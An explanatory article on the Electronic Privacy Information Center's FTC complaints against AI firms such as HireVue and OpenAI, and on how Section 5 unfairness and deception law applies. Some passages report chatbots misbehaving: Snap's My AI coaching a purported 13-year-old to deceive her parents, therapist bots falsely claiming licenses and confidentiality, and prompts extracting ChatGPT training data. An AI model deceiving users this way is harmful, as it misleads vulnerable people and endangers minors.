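# The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its complaints against AI companies

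## EPIC and how a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission works

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy organization in Washington, DC, that works on privacy, government surveillance and artificial intelligence. It has no regulatory power, so much of its influence depends on persuading bodies that do, above all the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law against most kinds of business. Since 2019 EPIC has filed complaints asking the FTC to act against companies that sell or use AI systems, including HireVue, which makes hiring software, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

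### The organization

David Banisar, Marc Rotenberg and David Sobel founded EPIC in 1994 as a project that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility ran jointly with the Fund for Constitutional Government, according to History of Information's *Banisar, Rotenberg & Sobel Found the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)*. One of its first campaigns was an internet petition against the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the National Security Agency that would have let the government decrypt private calls.

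Rotenberg, a lawyer and former Senate Judiciary Committee counsel, led EPIC until 2020. His successor, Alan Butler, joined in 2011 and managed its litigation before becoming executive director in 2021, according to the biography he gave the same committee (Butler, 2025). EPIC still listed him as executive director and president in August 2026.

EPIC is a small organization, with 23 staff members, most of them lawyers, named in its annual report for 2024 (EPIC, 2025). It took in $3.03 million and spent $3.37 million that year, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Electronic Privacy Information Center*. According to its *Press Kit*, EPIC takes no support from corporations or government agencies, except for attorneys' fees and donations from employers that match their employees' donations. Its funders include the Ford Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Heising-Simons Foundation.

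Much of the rest comes from courts. When money from a class action settlement cannot practically reach the people harmed, a judge may send it to an organization that works on their behalf, an arrangement lawyers call *cy pres*. In EPIC's accounts for 2024, "awards", evidently this court money, made up about $1.4 million, or 45% of revenue. EPIC's *Cy Pres Awards* lists cases including Lane v. Facebook and litigation over Google Street View. So the funding rule excludes gifts from technology companies, but not money those companies pay under a settlement.

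Besides filing complaints with regulators, EPIC comments on rules and settlements that agencies propose. According to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission* page, the FTC cited its comments in December 2025 when it refused to release the head of SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring phones, from a 2021 order. EPIC also uses the Freedom of Information Act to obtain government records, sues when agencies withhold them, and files briefs in other parties' court cases. It occasionally sues companies directly. In 2024, EPIC and the National Association of Consumer Advocates sued the tenant-screening firm RentGrow under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law.

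After leaving EPIC in 2020, Rotenberg founded a separate nonprofit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which he now heads. CAIDP filed an FTC complaint about OpenAI on March 30, 2023. Meyer (2023) reported the filing the same day in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint, call for European regulators to step*. The complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), asked the Commission to investigate the company and block further commercial releases of GPT-4, then its newest model. Readers often credit this complaint to EPIC, an understandable mistake because Rotenberg wrote EPIC's 2019 complaint against HireVue. EPIC filed its own complaint about OpenAI nineteen months later, on October 29, 2024.

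### What Section 5 forbids

Both organizations relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement* (Fair, 2023), an outline by FTC staff, describes this as "broad authority". The ban is not limited to particular technologies, so the Commission can apply it to a chatbot without a new AI law from Congress. Deception and unfairness are separate charges, each with its own test, and a case needs only one of them.

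The test for deception comes from the Commission's 1983 policy statement. A company deceives when it makes a claim, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The Commission need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone lost money. Deception is therefore the easier charge in privacy cases, where the company has usually put its promise in writing and investigators can compare it with what the company does.

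A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but the test for unfairness is harder to meet than the test for deception. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), the Commission may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions. The practice must injure consumers substantially or be likely to, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid that injury, and any benefits to them or to competition must not outweigh it. Even great harm is not enough if consumers could reasonably have avoided it or if the practice does more good than damage.

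The FTC's case against DesignerWare, which EPIC cites in its OpenAI complaint, shows how these tests apply. DesignerWare sold software to stores that rent out computers. The software could secretly record renters' keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. In a complaint made final in 2013, the Commission treated the exposure of passwords, medical details and images from inside the home as substantial injury. Renters could not avoid the harm because they did not know the software was there, and the benefit to stores of tracking down missing computers did not outweigh it. The software also displayed fake registration windows to get renters to type in their contact details, which the Commission charged as deception.

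DesignerWare was also liable, in a sense, for the stores' conduct. Under the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, a company breaks Section 5 if it supplies others with the tools for unfair or deceptive acts. The idea dates back to at least 1922, when the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against an underwear maker whose labels exaggerated the wool in its products. Shopkeepers knew the truth but sold the underwear to customers who didn't. The doctrine matters a great deal for AI because a developer often sells a model to other businesses and never deals with the people it affects. But the doctrine applies most easily to tools that have little use except a harmful one. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so a complainant has to explain why its maker should be responsible for the unlawful ones.

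EPIC's AI complaints rely heavily on another part of Section 45(n), under which the Commission may count "established public policies" as one kind of evidence among others when judging unfairness. Under the next sentence of the statute, however, such considerations "may not serve as a primary basis for such determination". Congress added that limit in 1994, after a long dispute over the Commission's efforts in the 1970s to ban practices, including some television advertising to children, largely because the Commission thought them contrary to public policy. An official standard can therefore support a finding of unfairness, but it cannot replace proof of injury. EPIC mentions the permission but omits the limit in the legal summary of its filing against OpenAI, *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024).

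### From filing to outcome

Anyone may ask the FTC to investigate a company, and the Commission's rules don't require any particular form. EPIC's filings are legally just requests, though they look like lawsuits, with numbered paragraphs, a section on the facts, legal analysis and a list of the relief EPIC wants. EPIC does not become a party to any case that follows, and it has no right to see the evidence or receive an answer.

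Private parties such as EPIC cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and courts are very reluctant to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In 2012, EPIC asked a federal court to make the FTC enforce an existing privacy order against Google. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the FTC could decide whether to enforce the order.

If FTC staff decide to pursue a complaint, they can send the company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena for documents and written answers. Staff have to be selective. In *Testimony of John Davisson*, given for EPIC before a House subcommittee, Davisson (2024) pointed out that the Commission has far fewer resources than comparable regulators in other democracies. Investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders have trouble telling an active case from an unopened complaint.

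In 2023, for example, CAIDP asked the Commission about its OpenAI complaint and said, "To date, we have not even received an acknowledgement." That July, the Associated Press article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC over whether it violated consumer protection* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. CAIDP (2023) called this the investigation it had requested and argued that the Commission's questions closely followed the concerns in its complaint. CAIDP may be right, but ChatGPT's errors and its handling of personal data were already notorious by then, so the overlap in subject matter does not establish what prompted the staff to act.

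The staff may close an investigation, often with no public explanation, or the company may agree to a consent order, in which it accepts binding duties, usually without admitting fault. The Commission votes on the draft order, publishes it for comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. If the company will not settle, the Commission can bring a case before its own administrative judge or go to federal court.

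Consent orders often have mild terms, but they matter because the Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Once a final order is in place, each breach can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000. Orders commonly last 20 years.

### The Facebook order

The Facebook case, which began in December 2009, best explains EPIC's faith in this procedure. Facebook had just changed its privacy settings, making public some information that users had restricted, such as their lists of friends. On December 17, EPIC and other consumer groups filed a complaint with the FTC, charging that the changes were unfair and deceptive.

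Nearly two years later, on November 29, 2011, the Commission announced a settlement of eight charges against Facebook. The charges centered on the December 2009 changes, which the Commission treated as both deceptive and unfair because Facebook had not warned users properly and had overridden choices they had already made. Other charges included a claim that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to.

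The order became final in August 2012 and imposed no fine. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy or security of users' information, and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook had to cut off access to a user's material within 30 days of the user deleting their account. It also had to set up a comprehensive privacy program and have an independent assessor review it every two years for 20 years.

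In its announcement, the FTC acknowledged that EPIC and a coalition of consumer groups had filed complaints about Facebook's practices, which is more recognition than most complainants get. EPIC says its 2009 and 2010 filings helped the Commission establish the privacy programs at Facebook and Google. The match between the complaint and the charges makes EPIC's claim plausible, but the Commission might have acted against Facebook anyway, since the 2009 changes had caused a public outcry.

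EPIC soon grew dissatisfied with how the FTC enforced the order. When news broke in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, EPIC sued the FTC for the assessors' reports, in a case it calls *EPIC v. FTC (Facebook Assessments)*. In a March 2019 statement, reposted in *EPIC Seeks from FTC All Consumer Complaints about Facebook* (Dissent, 2019), EPIC complained that the Commission had still not fined Facebook or found a single violation of the order. Four months later the Commission did both, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the agency's largest privacy penalty at the time. EPIC (2019) claims that another of its complaints, about Facebook's use of facial recognition, contributed to that settlement.

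Without the 2012 order, the Commission could not have threatened such a penalty. The best argument for EPIC's method is that a filing that costs little may lead to an order the Commission can enforce years later. But the method is slow and depends on the Commission: almost a decade passed between the first complaint and the fine, and the Commission decided at every step whether to act. In 2020 EPIC petitioned the FTC for a general rule on commercial AI, arguing that defining unfair and deceptive practices in advance would make enforcement easier.

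### The standards behind the AI complaints

Facebook had broken promises. With AI systems, the objection is often to the practice itself, such as scoring people by a method they cannot see or contest, and the company may never have promised anything different. EPIC then has to argue that the practice is unfair, and it looks for official standards that could count as established public policies, two of which come up most often in its work on AI.

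The members of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States, adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019 together with several other countries. EPIC's *Consumer Cases* lists five principles. AI should contribute to growth that benefits everyone, respect human values and treat people fairly, be transparent enough for people to understand its results, and work safely and reliably, and the organizations behind it should answer for how it performs. Transparency is the most useful principle to a complainant because it includes giving people harmed by an AI system enough information to challenge the result. But the principles are a recommendation, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

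The Universal Guidelines for AI, which EPIC cites, are a few months older and considerably stricter. The Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC set up in 1996 to bring civil society groups into internet policy, announced them in Brussels on October 23, 2018, and Rotenberg helped to draft them. The twelve guidelines include a right to have a human make the final decision, a ban on secret profiling, and a duty to shut down any system that people can no longer control. They are non-binding and the United States has not adopted them into law, as the National Law Review noted in an article on the HireVue complaint.

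EPIC's lawyers seem aware of the difference. In the HireVue complaint, according to EPIC's summary, they called the OECD Principles "established public policies" within the meaning of the FTC Act, but described the Universal Guidelines only as recommended standards. In the OpenAI complaint five years later, they kept the OECD Principles in their list of established policies, left out the Universal Guidelines, and added three federal documents.

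Even the OECD Principles are open to challenge. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the Commission wrote that when it relies heavily on a public policy, that policy should appear in "formal sources such as statutes, judicial decisions, or the Constitution". An international recommendation, even one the US government has endorsed, has much less legal force than those sources.

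## EPIC's case against HireVue, OpenAI and other AI companies

EPIC's lawyers repeatedly cite official AI standards in their complaints, but their main argument doesn't depend on those standards. Section 5 already applies to AI, and it requires a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim it makes to consumers. A firm that sells "employability" scores, or a language model that millions of people will consult, is making claims about what its product can do, and it should be able to show that the product works and treats people fairly. The people affected can't supply that evidence because only the company can see the data, code and test results, so EPIC wants the company to carry the burden of proof.

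Arguing from missing evidence works better in deception cases, where the Commission can ask a company to back up its claims. In an unfairness case, the Commission has to prove injury, and a company's failure to publish its tests does not show that its product hurts anyone. EPIC's lawyers still tend to treat the missing evidence as part of the violation, as they did with HireVue.

### HireVue

HireVue, based in Utah, sells employers a way to screen job applicants by video. Applicants record answers to set questions and upload them, according to *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI Based Facial Scanning Software*, a post on the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin. Software then analyzes their words, voices and facial movements and estimates qualities such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", as reported in The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint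 against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). Employers can use the results to decide whom to hire, but applicants never learn their scores.

EPIC filed its complaint with the FTC on November 6, 2019, and based much of its description on HireVue's own statements. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company claimed to collect "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including the applicant's "intonation", "inflection" and "emotions". Facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of a score and the applicant's language for the rest. EPIC said HireVue had more than 700 client employers. That figure may include all HireVue's customers, since The Washington Post reported that more than 100 employers had used the AI-scored assessments, on over a million applicants.

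The deception count is based on HireVue's assurance to applicants that it did not use "facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity recognition purposes". EPIC argued that the FTC's definition of facial recognition includes "technologies that analyze facial geometry to predict demographic characteristics, expression, or emotions", so HireVue did use it and had no reasonable basis for denying it. EPIC also noted that the FTC had charged Facebook with deception over facial recognition four months earlier.

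On its website, EPIC quotes only the first half of HireVue's sentence. The full sentence may mean only that HireVue did not use faces to identify people, which EPIC did not dispute. The count then depends on whether a reasonable applicant would have understood it that way or concluded that the software ignored her face. HireVue also openly advertised its facial analysis. EPIC saw a contradiction between the two statements, but an applicant who had read both might have understood the difference between analyzing a face and using it to identify someone.

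To support its unfairness count, EPIC cited the secrecy of the algorithms and evidence that such tools are often biased. HireVue built its models from data about an employer's top performers, so if a company had mostly promoted one kind of person, the software could favor similar applicants. EPIC quoted a University of Maryland business school guide that warned students that "Robots compare you against existing success stories". EPIC also cited research in which software read black faces as angrier than white ones, according to LexBlog. It asked how a system that tracks eye contact and tone of voice would treat applicants with autism or Parkinson's disease.

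HireVue claimed to use "world-class bias testing". EPIC had no measurements of HireVue's own software to counter that claim and relied on studies of similar tools, yet it called HireVue's results "biased, unprovable and not replicable". Calling them both "biased" and "unprovable" is inconsistent, because outsiders who cannot test a system cannot know that it is biased. They can reasonably suspect it, and EPIC's better point is that HireVue should have been required to establish whether its scores were biased before selling them.

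### One applicant and the unfairness test

Suppose a graduate applies for a job with one of HireVue's clients. She uploads her video, the software gives her a low score, and the employer turns her down. To show that HireVue treated her unfairly, EPIC has to satisfy all three parts of the unfairness test: the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, she couldn't reasonably have avoided that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh it.

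EPIC alleges that HireVue harmed the applicant's privacy and her finances. HireVue collected data about her face and voice and analyzed it by a method she could not inspect, so she could not properly consent. EPIC claims that in some cases the algorithms were secret "even to HireVue itself". She also lost the chance of a contract with the employer and must now spend time and money looking for another. EPIC describes applicants as people "seeking to contract" with companies, probably because Section 5 protects consumers and a job applicant is not obviously one.

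Financial injury is hard to prove in her case because a human recruiter might have rejected her too, and she can't tell whether the score made the difference. But Section 45(n) also covers practices "likely to cause" injury, and if the scores were unreliable, then among a million applicants some must have lost jobs because of them. Much therefore depends on whether the scores were unreliable.

EPIC is more convincing on whether the applicant could have avoided the harm. She had no way to opt out of the assessment or meaningfully challenge the result. She could have applied elsewhere, but hundreds of major employers used HireVue, so she might well have faced the same software.

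On benefits, EPIC argues that HireVue had not shown a legitimate purpose for collecting biometric data or using unproven algorithms, and that employers had long had other ways to judge applicants. This legal argument is weak because EPIC does not weigh applicants' losses against employers' savings. As The Washington Post noted, employers used the software because it lowered recruiting costs and sped up hiring.

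EPIC argued that the same secrecy breached the OECD AI Principles, because applicants could neither understand their results nor contest them. According to Bloomberg Law, EPIC asked the Commission to halt HireVue's scoring until the company made "substantial changes in business practices". It also asked the Commission to make HireVue publish the algorithms and criteria behind the scores.

### Guests, students and benefit claimants

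Before its complaint against HireVue, EPIC had asked the FTC to investigate Universal Tennis Rating, a secret system for scoring high school athletes. After HireVue, EPIC made much the same argument on behalf of other people rated by software using undisclosed methods.

In February 2020 EPIC complained to the FTC about Airbnb, which scores reservations for risk before confirming them. According to EPIC's *In re Airbnb*, the company owned a patent for rating a person's "trustworthiness" from sources such as social media posts and the scores of the person's associates, and for detecting traits including neuroticism and "badness". EPIC called the scoring unfair and argued that the scores were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that requires reporting agencies to take care over accuracy and show people their files.

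A patent describes what a system could do, though. EPIC conceded in a follow-up letter, *Supplemental information concerning In re Airbnb complaint* (2022), that "little is known" about how Airbnb used this patent. The letter concerned Airbnb's new software for blocking bookings likely to lead to parties. EPIC wanted the company to publish the factors and logic of such systems and have independent testers check them before use. EPIC also listed the Universal Guidelines for AI among "established public policies", a bolder claim than it had made against HireVue.

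In December 2020 EPIC filed a complaint with the attorney general of the District of Columbia against five companies that monitor students taking exams remotely: Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. EPIC brought the complaint under the District's consumer protection law and the FTC Act. It objected to the secret algorithms that flag suspected cheating, and argued that taking students' biometric data and filming their homes harms them even when the software makes no mistakes. One of its deception charges was against ProctorU, which promised to use test-takers' personal information only for proctoring but, according to its chief executive, kept a "Hall of Fame" video of alleged cheating.

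EPIC had more concrete evidence against Thomson Reuters, whose Fraud Detect software flags suspected fraud in public benefit programs. Its complaint of January 3, 2024 cited a California state report that another Thomson Reuters product, ID Risk Analytics, had flagged 600,000 legitimate claimants and was right only 46% of the time. EPIC believes the two products run on the same underlying system. It alleged violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act and of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and asked the FTC to seek the deletion of the model. EPIC also found that Thomson Reuters had offered Fraud Detect to agencies in at least 42 states, and that often neither the agencies nor the claimants knew how the system produced its alerts.

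Later that month EPIC joined the National Health Law Program and Upturn, another nonprofit, in the *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024). They alleged that a faulty Deloitte system used to decide Medicaid eligibility in Texas had harmed the finances and health of hundreds of thousands of people.

### OpenAI

When EPIC filed its complaint against OpenAI on October 29, 2024, the FTC had been investigating the company for more than a year. EPIC believed the investigation had focused on what OpenAI did directly to consumers. EPIC's complaint covers that conduct in two counts, unfairness and deception, and adds a third about the models OpenAI supplies to other businesses.

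In its unfairness count, EPIC first objects to how OpenAI handled training data. OpenAI gathered vast amounts of text from the web, including personal information, without the consent of the people concerned. Some may never have known the information was public, because a relative had posted it or someone had published it to harass them. EPIC argues that holding so much personal data exposes people to leaks, fraud and identity theft. It also argues that OpenAI failed to check the data properly for errors and bias, which makes false and discriminatory output more likely. As evidence, EPIC cites research published by the real estate company Redfin, which found that users could get ChatGPT to filter home listings in ways that violated the Fair Housing Act.

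EPIC argues that it was nearly impossible for people to avoid these harms. Before anything went wrong, they would have to discover that OpenAI had used their data, and OpenAI does not explain in detail what it holds. They would then have to persuade the company to remove the data, but its deletion process covers users' prompts and not the material it trained on. Even that might not help, because engineers generally cannot remove one person's data from a finished model without retraining it. EPIC adds that OpenAI's published safety practices deal with dangers such as biological weapons and do little about the everyday errors and bias that consumers face.

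EPIC overstates its case when it claims that consumers received "no benefit" for unknowingly providing the data. By its own figures, around 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. EPIC has a better argument when it compares OpenAI's conduct with a more careful way of building the same products. If people would enjoy the same benefits under stricter data collection and testing, those benefits cannot justify the laxer methods. But EPIC does not try to show that OpenAI could have built equally useful models under those stricter standards.

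The deception count concerns three things, including OpenAI's public claims that its models do not store copies of their training information and "do not have access to training information after they have learned from it". EPIC calls these claims "demonstrably false", citing a 2023 experiment in which researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities used certain prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data. EPIC gives the amount as megabytes in one paragraph and up to a gigabyte in another. The experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's assurances could mislead people. But it does not support EPIC's conclusion that ChatGPT can "directly access" the original data, since a model can reproduce passages it memorized in training without access to the originals.

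EPIC also charges that OpenAI misled people about their rights. OpenAI said in its privacy policy that people might be able to have personal information corrected or deleted, but EPIC found that the removal form was open only to residents of 35 countries, not including the United States. Applicants had to supply the relevant prompts and other evidence, and OpenAI reserved the right to refuse. OpenAI also warned in the policy that the complexity of its models might prevent a correction. EPIC replied that privacy law has no exception for companies that find it hard to comply.

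In its last and broadest deception charge, EPIC argues that OpenAI deceives consumers by releasing products that it knows will mislead them, and that a general warning about mistakes does not excuse this. EPIC also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who believes that language models by their nature cannot avoid producing falsehoods. If LeCun is right, then under EPIC's theory nearly every chatbot company would be violating Section 5, however prominent its warnings.

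### Snapchat's My AI and the supply of models

In its third count, EPIC accuses OpenAI of providing the means and instrumentalities for other companies' unfair and deceptive acts. OpenAI sells access to its models through an interface that lets developers build them into their own products, and by early 2024 users had made more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT. EPIC argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its customers do because it knew its models were prone to errors, bias and security flaws, and because customers could not correct the underlying model.

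Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is the most detailed example in the complaint. Snap launched it in February 2023 using OpenAI's technology and later opened it to all of Snapchat's 750 million users, many of them teenagers. Snap warned that My AI "can be tricked into saying just about anything" and apologized "in advance." EPIC alleges that the chatbot coached a 13-year-old on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. EPIC's source is a social media post by the technology critic Tristan Harris, describing a test in which an adult colleague signed up as a 13-year-old girl. The reply was still alarming, but the complaint gives the impression that a real child received it.

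My AI fits EPIC's theory in one respect, because a company with direct access to children had built a product on a model it could not repair. But EPIC also complains that Snap kept conversations indefinitely and that My AI seemed to have access to users' locations even when they had turned location services off. These complaints fit the theory less well, because they look like the result of Snap's decisions about its own data rather than its use of OpenAI's model.

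EPIC asked the Commission for an injunction and a long list of duties. OpenAI would have to:

- stop any unlawful collection, use or disclosure of data, and stop misrepresenting its data practices and the accuracy of its models;
- test its models for errors and bias before and during use, and help its business customers do the same;
- pay for regular audits by independent experts, and give the Commission compliance and incident reports;
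- follow the OECD AI Principles, the Universal Guidelines for AI and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI;
- delete data, algorithms and models that it had built from illegally obtained data or deployed with an unacceptable risk of harm.

EPIC borrowed several of these remedies from the FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its stores. The most severe is model deletion, which lawyers usually discuss as a remedy for improperly obtained data. EPIC would extend it to models that are too inaccurate or biased in use. Either ground could require OpenAI to destroy its main products and train replacements.

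### Therapy chatbots

In June 2025, EPIC co-signed a complaint about chatbots that pose as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, where users create characters for others to talk to. The Consumer Federation of America led the coalition, which sent the complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and the District of Columbia.

The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) contains four main allegations: the chatbots falsely claim to be licensed, they falsely promise confidentiality, the companies allow characters that their own terms of use prohibit, and the companies' warnings are inadequate. On Character.AI, for instance, a notice that the therapist was not a real person disappeared after the first few messages. The most popular therapist character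 on the site had 46 million interactions.

The coalition tested the chatbots itself. It created a "trauma therapist" on Character.AI and stated in the description that the character was unlicensed, but in conversation the chatbot claimed to have a North Carolina license and gave its number as 5255, which the state's social work board had not issued to anyone. A Meta chatbot described its conversations as "completely confidential" and protected by health privacy law, although Meta's policies allow the company to use what people type for advertising.

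These tests also help the coalition answer a possible defense under Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. The companies might blame the users who create the characters, but the creator of the trauma therapist had written the opposite of what the chatbot produced, so the false claim must have come from the company's model. The coalition asked regulators to investigate the companies and hold them responsible. It also wanted Character.AI to ban characters that impersonate therapists, doctors and lawyers, as the company already banned some others, including Adolf Hitler.

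### Where the evidence comes from

EPIC rarely tests products itself. Its complaints rely mostly on companies' marketing and privacy policies, press reports and published research, though the Thomson Reuters complaint also uses some government records. EPIC has little choice when a company keeps its system secret. It also only has to persuade the Commission's staff to investigate, since they can demand documents that EPIC cannot get. This approach works well for deception claims, where the company's own statements are part of the proof.

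EPIC's complaints are less reliable for showing how a particular product behaves. To support its claim that OpenAI's models are biased, EPIC cites a Bloomberg analysis of more than 5,000 AI-generated images, in which people with better-paid jobs tended to have lighter skin. Those images came from Stable Diffusion, another company's image generator. EPIC does have evidence against OpenAI's own image generator, because OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the problem.

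## How the companies and the Commission responded

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020, a few months after EPIC complained about it, although the FTC had not ordered it to. EPIC attributes the change to its complaint, while HireVue credits its own research. The present Commission reads Section 5 more narrowly than EPIC's lawyers do.

### HireVue drops facial analysis

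HireVue denied doing anything illegal (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). The company announced on January 12, 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis, but it had made the change in March 2020, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from SHRM, a trade association for human resources staff. HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021, *Industry leadership*), explained that software had become so much better at analyzing language that nonverbal data no longer improved the predictions much. She told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Since nonverbal data can also include tone of voice, facial data alone may have contributed even less.

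These figures measure something different from the ones in EPIC's complaint, which gave the share of a score that came from facial expressions as 10% to 30%. A smile can count for a lot in a score and still add almost nothing to its accuracy if the software could have made the same prediction from the applicant's words. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely".

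HireVue's explanation partly supports EPIC's 2019 argument that the company had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting biometric data. Facial data may have been more useful to HireVue's older models, which were worse at language. But by 2020 the company's researchers had found that it did not need facial data for most jobs.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, answered other parts of the complaint in interviews. EPIC wanted the company to publish its algorithms. Parker told SHRM that it could, but that this wouldn't help anyone because HireVue had thousands of models, each customized for a particular role at a particular employer. That is a weak answer to an applicant, who only needs to know about the model that assessed her. Parker was more persuasive about the benefits, which EPIC had barely weighed. Some customers interviewed thousands of people a day, and he argued that human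 recruiters could not assess them all consistently. He also told Wired (*Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, 2021) that some clients let applicants opt out of automated screening, though applicants to other employers had no such choice.

HireVue released an outside audit on the same day as its announcement. It had hired ORCAA (2021), a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine its ready-made assessments for campus and early-career hiring. The auditors concluded that these "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", a line HireVue quoted in its publicity. But they recommended that HireVue check for bias against people with different accents. Minority applicants were also more likely to give very short answers, which the software had trouble scoring and disproportionately sent to human reviewers. The audit provided some of the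 independent testing EPIC had wanted, but it did not cover all of HireVue's algorithms and left the thousands of customized models largely unexamined.

HireVue also kept the rest of its scoring system. EPIC (2021) objected that the company would still analyze applicants' speech, intonation and behavior, which posed similar privacy and discrimination risks. Parker replied that the software mainly assessed a transcript of the answers and did not analyze accent or diction. Zuloaga acknowledged that pauses and tone were still small factors, and said that HireVue was checking them for bias.

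An FTC spokeswoman told Bloomberg Law in 2019 that the agency had received the complaint, but she declined to comment further. The FTC has taken no publicly known action against HireVue since, so any influence EPIC had on the company came through publicity or the fear of an investigation.

HireVue (2021) claimed in a press release that it had removed facial analysis "proactively", and credited its research. But Parker acknowledged to Wired that public outcry had partly influenced the decision. He said the feature had some value for customers, "but it wasn't worth the concern". EPIC added to that outcry but did not start it, since The Washington Post had published a critical article about the software two weeks before EPIC filed its complaint.

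An Illinois law took effect in January 2020, two months before HireVue dropped facial analysis. It requires employers to tell applicants when AI will analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. HireVue supported the law, which did not ban facial analysis, so the law cannot have forced the company to drop it. Most likely, facial analysis had become so much less useful to HireVue that bad publicity was enough to make the company abandon it. EPIC deserves some credit for the publicity, but it did not get HireVue to stop scoring applicants or to publish its methods.

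### OpenAI and the therapy chatbots

EPIC's complaint against OpenAI has had even less visible effect. The FTC was already investigating the company when EPIC complained, so the complaint cannot have prompted the investigation. No outcome of the investigation or FTC response to EPIC appears to be public. The Commission may still be investigating, or it may have stopped without announcing it.

The Commission opened a wider inquiry into chatbots on September 11, 2025, three months after EPIC and its allies complained about chatbots posing as therapists. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Snap, Meta and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they assessed the risks to children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions, and what they told parents. The orders rest on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the Commission to demand information for a study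 without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that the study was still under way in March 2026.

Some of the companies defended their products to the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). Snap called My AI "transparent and clear about its capabilities and limitations". Character.AI pointed to "prominent disclaimers in every chat", though EPIC's coalition had complained in June that one such notice disappeared after a few messages. A disclaimer also does little good if the chatbot contradicts it by claiming to hold a license. Meta declined to comment, and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

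Nothing public links this inquiry to the coalition's complaint. The coalition was mainly concerned with false claims about licenses and confidentiality, whereas the FTC asked about companionship and children. Ortutay mentions lawsuits by the parents of two teenagers who killed themselves, one against Character.AI and one against OpenAI. Those cases were closer to the subject of the inquiry than the complaint was, and drew far more attention.

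The coalition had also written to every state attorney general. In August 2025, two months after the coalition complained, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had deceptively marketed themselves as mental health tools. The coalition had made much the same charge against the same two targets. Paxton could have come to the issue independently, but his investigation is the most plausible example of the complaint having an effect.

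Other states focused on harm to minors. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to AI companies that August about chatbots having sexualized conversations with children. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers who defend companies in such cases, says Kentucky was the first state to sue a chatbot company. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI encourages emotional attachment and that children can easily get around its filters. Like the coalition's complaint, the suit objects to characters labeled "psychologists" or "therapists", but it relies on state law and mostly concerns other harms.

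Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats, and two months later OpenAI published new principles for how its models should treat teenagers. Families' lawsuits and pressure from regulators are enough to explain both decisions. Neither change would help an adult who believes a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist.

### Objections to EPIC's legal argument

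A company's lawyers could easily challenge EPIC's use of official AI standards, because the FTC cannot treat public policy as the main ground for calling a practice unfair. EPIC's best reply is that its case rests on injury to consumers and that the standards only support it. The Commission itself uses public policy this way in the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), a draft policy on prices that companies set using personal data. It argues that hidden pricing can injure consumers, then cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act and state insurance laws to support requiring disclosure. Those laws are binding, however, so the Commission would have good reason to give the nonbinding OECD AI Principles less weight.

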